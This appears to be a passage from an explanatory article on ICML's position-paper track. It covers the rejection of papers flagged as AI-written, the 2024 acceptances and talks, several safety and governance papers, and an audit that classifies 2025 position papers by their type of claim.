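Of the 178 rejected papers, 77 had scores of at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and met a further condition, such as having an author with another desk-rejected paper. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or declared nothing. Authors normally could not appeal any of these rejections. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors could submit a version history showing that they had developed the substance themselves and checked the AI's edits.

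The case for the 77 is fairly strong. Earlier audits had put Pangram's false alarm rate below 0.1%, and in the organisers' own test it flagged none of the clearly permitted uses, such as proofreading, though that test used only ten passages. The extra condition applied to some of the 79 is harder to defend, since an author could lose a paper without appeal partly because of a co-author's separate submission.

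ICML had no comparable restriction in 2024. It let authors use large language models as general writing aids as long as they took full responsibility for the text, but they could not name a model as an author. AI-written papers were probably a much smaller problem then, since even at NeurIPS in 2025 Pangram flagged every passage in only 8.2% of position papers. But the 2024 review form would not have helped much against them, because two of its five scores were for clear writing and for discussing relevant literature, and a language model can do both passably in minutes.

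## What was accepted, and whether it served the aim

ICML accepted 75 position papers in the track's first year. According to ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024), the main track accepted more than 2,600 papers, or 27.5% of submissions. About one in 35 accepted papers was therefore a position paper.

In roughly the first 85% of ICML's online list of the year's papers, 59 titles begin with "Position:", and the programme of talks includes another five. That makes at least 64, which is consistent with the count of 75 but does not confirm it.

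The organisers had expected similar acceptance rates in the two tracks. Whether the rates were similar is unknown, because ICML's fact sheet doesn't give the number of position papers submitted. If a forum user's figures are right, the 27.5% is probably the rate for both tracks together. In the thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, the user wrote that 2,610 of 9,473 papers were accepted in 2024, 144 of them as talks. ICML also counted 144 talks, and its count included some on position papers.

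The same user quoted an official email from 2025, when ICML accepted 3,260 papers, about a quarter more than the year before. Position papers fell from 75 to 73, so the track did not grow with the conference.

Judging by their titles, about 20 of the 64 position papers from 2024 deal with AI safety, ethics or governance. Most of the others concern how researchers build, test and explain models, often within a single specialty. One recommends tensor networks, a mathematical tool, as a way to make AI greener, and another calls for more research on foundation models for data in tables. ICML wrote in its 2026 call that position papers generally take a "meta-level perspective" on machine learning, with a wider scope than any one area. Quite a few of the 2024 papers would not fit that description well.

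### Eight minutes for, two against

Every talk at the conference lasted fifteen minutes. Main-track speakers presented for twelve and took questions for three. Position-paper speakers spent eight minutes arguing their position and two presenting at least one opposing view, which left five for open discussion. Anyone, including the authors, could ask a question or simply comment. ICML gave authors a contact address in case they were unsure how to present an opposing position.

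This suits discussion better than the usual questions do, because someone who disagrees can argue openly instead of disguising the argument as a question. But in five minutes only four or five people could speak for a minute each, and the next speaker was setting up during the last minute. The authors also chose and presented the opposing view themselves, and they had little reason to make it persuasive. Giving those two minutes to a critic would have been a harder test of the paper.

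At least nine of the 75 position papers (12%) received talks, compared with about 5% of other papers. Papers without a talk had only a poster. The organisers evidently wanted people to hear the position papers' arguments and respond to them.

### Two sessions and two Best Papers

Eight of the nine talks took place in two sessions on Tuesday 23 July. The morning session, *Oral 1B Positions on How We Do Machine Learning Research*, opened with Florian Karl and three co-authors, who want researchers to publish negative results. They argued that judging papers mainly by how well a new method predicts makes the field inefficient and gives researchers the wrong incentives. Longpre and colleagues followed with their safe harbor proposal. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini questioned a common way of protecting privacy. Jessica Dai closed the session by arguing that, on ethical questions,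 people should view AI as the outcome of political processes, not as an agent.

The afternoon session, ICML's *Oral 2B Positions on AI Opportunities and Risks for Society*, had one talk on AI governance, one on autonomous weapons and two on open models. In the weapons talk, Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war. They also expected an arms race to lead to misguided national security restrictions on AI research. They thought this danger had received little attention compared with superintelligent AI, even though it requires fewer assumptions about future technology.

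The paper by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, which won a Best Paper award, is about differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. This protection usually makes a model less accurate. Developers can recover much of the lost accuracy by first training the model on public data without protection, then training it further on the sensitive data with protection. For example, a hospital might start with a model trained on web text and adapt it to patient notes.

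Tramèr and his co-authors doubted that a model trained on huge amounts of text scraped from the web deserves to be called privacy-preserving, since reusing technically public information can harm people. They also doubted that existing benchmarks show how well such models work on sensitive data, which may look nothing like the web. Their third objection was that the best models are so large that the hospital might have to send its notes to an outside company with more computing power, giving up privacy in another way. The paper's title, which starts with "Considerations for", would not have satisfied ICML's 2025 title rule.

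A second position paper, "Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It" by Dora Zhao and three co-authors, is among the ten Best Papers listed in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024). They examined 135 image and text datasets and found that the people who assemble datasets often call them diverse without defining the word or checking that it applies. A developer might call a collection of faces diverse because it covers fifty countries, even if nearly everyone in it is under thirty. Zhao and her co-authors used methods from the social sciences for defining such a concept, making it measurable and testing the measurement. They presented the paper alongside three main-track papers in ICML's *Oral 3E Data and Society*, rather than in either of the two position sessions.

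Position papers thus won a fifth of the awards with about 3% of the accepted papers. Two winners are too few to show that the track's papers were better on average, but reviewers and organisers clearly did not treat them as lesser work. The two winners had competed directly with technical work such as Genie, a model that generates interactive virtual worlds. That comparison is no longer possible because ICML now gives position papers a separate award, which appears in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) and again in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

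### What the safety and governance papers asked for

Longpre and colleagues wanted AI companies to offer researchers a legal safe harbor, protecting them from legal action, and a technical one, protecting them from account suspensions. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is little help if they lose access to the model halfway through a test.

"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", a 2025 ICML position paper among those Yang and colleagues audited, followed up on this proposal. It argues for stronger third-party evaluation and better ways to disclose flaws in AI systems. Longpre is again the first author, joined by seven of his 22 co-authors on the safe harbor paper and 26 new people. The argument gained supporters, but this is not evidence that any company adopted a safe harbor.

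Anka Reuel and three co-authors addressed both governments and researchers. They surveyed policy documents from public bodies in the EU, the US and China, looking for proposed policies that depend on technology that does not yet exist or work well enough. For instance, a rule requiring developers to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability will achieve little if nobody has a reliable test for that ability. Reuel and her co-authors called for research to close these gaps and for more technical experts in the institutions that write and enforce the rules. Both proposals suited a machine learning conference because many of the people who could do the research or take the jobs were in the audience.

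Sayash Kapoor and colleagues addressed the dispute over open foundation models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, then run and change it. This makes open models easier to customise, but their use is hard to monitor. The authors saw significant benefits in open models, with caveats, for innovation, competition, transparency and the distribution of power.

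Kapoor and colleagues' main contribution was a framework for judging misuse by marginal risk, the danger that open models add beyond that of existing technology. If a chatbot explains how to make a dangerous chemical, the marginal risk depends on how much harder it would be to learn the same thing from a search engine or a library. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk. They also thought researchers often disagreed because their studies covered different parts of the problem and made different assumptions.

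The lack of evidence that open models add much danger does not show that they add little, and an opponent of open release could fairly reply that a developer cannot take weights back once people have downloaded them. That side got little time in the session. Immediately before Kapoor's talk, Francisco Eiras and colleagues had argued for responsible open-sourcing of generative AI in the near and medium term, after rating 40 language models for openness. Neither team argued that developers should keep powerful models closed, so that case would have come up only in the short opposing-view slots or in remarks from the audience.

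The social choice paper by Conitzer and colleagues argues that AI developers should use social choice theory when deciding whose preferences an AI system should follow. Developers often train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, or on a written list of principles to which people have contributed. People disagree, so developers need some way to combine their views. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle with no winner. Social choice theorists have long studied such problems.

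Their paper drew on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, so in this case the track did turn a discussion held outside technical papers into something anyone can read and cite.

### The audit of 2025 papers

Yang and colleagues judged the position tracks by whether they set research agendas, a more ambitious aim than the discussion ICML had promised in 2024. They collected 191 papers submitted to the 2025 tracks, 96 from ICML and 95 from NeurIPS, each with at least one complete review. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, on every paper three times and used the majority answer to sort the papers by their main type of claim, among other things.

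| Type of claim | What the authors argue | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformist | The field should adjust or improve an existing practice | 143 | 74.9% |
| Normative | The field should adopt a direction or commitment it is not pursuing | 33 | 17.3% |
| Descriptive | The field is in a certain state, with no clear recommendation | 11 | 5.8% |
| Predictive | The field is heading somewhere, in a way that evidence could refute | 4 | 2.1% |

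At ICML the reformist share was 79.2% and the normative share only 11.5%. NeurIPS had 70.5% and 23.2%.

The sorting looks reliable enough to support the broad result. A second language model agreed with Gemini on 85% of the papers, though it had seen Gemini's answers. A person who had not seen them agreed on 81%. Yang and colleagues calculated that reformist papers would still make up more than 60% if they counted the disagreements between the two models in the least favourable way.

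It is less clear whether the result measures agenda-setting. Yang and colleagues compared the 2025 papers with famous work that changed the field, including the 2017 paper on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* from 2016. Using their own categories, they classed none of these works as normative and most as descriptive or reformist. A track full of papers as influential as the Transformer paper could therefore score zero on this measure. The researchers acknowledged this and put more weight on another difference. Influential papers usually gave others something new to build on or test, such as a dataset, a measurement method or a plan for experiments, while many of the 2025 papers criticised something that already existed.

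That comparison has a weakness, because Yang and colleagues hand-picked famous papers that were already known to have succeeded. Nearly any year's papers would look unambitious beside them, including most of ICML's main track. A sample of ordinary technical papers from 2025 would have shown whether position papers are unusually unambitious.

### Evidence, ratings and falsifiability

Gemini also scored each paper from 0 to 5 for how much its argument depended on something concrete, such as a benchmark, a measurement or a proposed experiment. The average was 3.08, and only about one paper in eight had nothing concrete. But the scores were almost unrelated to reviewers' ratings. The rank correlation was 0.04 overall and 0.07 at ICML, where 1 means two scores put papers in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

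This does not mean that reviewers ignored evidence. ICML asked for evidence only where appropriate, and an argument about values can be excellent without a benchmark. The score was also the least reliable part of the audit, since the two language models agreed on it only half the time. Random errors weaken a correlation, but they would have to be very large to reduce a strong one to 0.04.

The missing papers are a bigger problem. OpenReview, which hosts the reviews, does not show desk-rejected papers or rejected papers that their authors withdrew, so the ICML sample contains 73 accepted papers and only 23 rejected ones. If authors with weak evidence received low ratings and then withdrew, the sample could fail to show a real link between evidence and ratings. Withdrawals could also have distorted the shares in the table if one type of paper was withdrawn more often than others.

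Normative and reformist papers received similar ratings, averaging 6.29 and 6.24 after Yang and colleagues converted both conferences' scores to the same ten-point scale. Yang and colleagues suspect that reviewers favour critiques, but there is no sign in these averages that reviewers marked down proposals for new directions. Authors may still have expected lower ratings for such proposals and written safer papers instead, which an audit of submitted work can't detect.

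Only one of the 191 papers explicitly stated what observation would undermine its position. Gemini rated every paper as one for which a reader could work out such a test, but that rating is too generous to separate good papers from bad. ICML did not ask for such a statement in 2025, so its absence shows what authors do by default more than any failure to follow the rules. Yang and colleagues want papers to be required to end their introductions with a sentence naming the observation or experiment that would count against them. Reuel and her co-authors might name a finding that regulators with few technical staff enforce AI rules as well as those with many, which would tell a reviewer more than another paragraph on why governance matters.

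### Does critique come first?

Yang and colleagues considered the reply that critique has to come before new directions. Researchers had to see where an older design failed, for example, before they would abandon it for the Transformer. On this view, a track in which three-quarters of the papers criticise current practice will lead to new directions later. Yang and colleagues partly agreed, but they doubted that new directions would follow without encouragement. Their data come from a single year and can't settle the question.

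They also conceded that many papers both criticise and propose. In 2024, for example, Zhao and her co-authors showed that dataset makers use "diverse" loosely, then explained how to measure diversity. Under the audit's rules, such a paper gets only one label, probably reformist, even though it gives other researchers a method to use.

The audit included no papers from 2024, the track's first year, which may have been different. At least a dozen of the 64 known titles from that year recommend a line of research, including "Position: A Call for Embodied AI" and "Position: Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL". That is close to the normative share in the 2025 sample, but titles don't reliably show what a paper mainly argues, and some of these papers may have been promoting work their authors were already doing.

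Yang and colleagues suggest that the organisers keep welcoming critiques but state in the call for papers that they particularly want new directions, testable predictions and positions that come with something others can build on. ICML's stated goal in 2025 was still discussion, which the audit did not measure. Measuring it would require finding out who replied to these papers, at the conference or in print, and whether anyone changed their mind.
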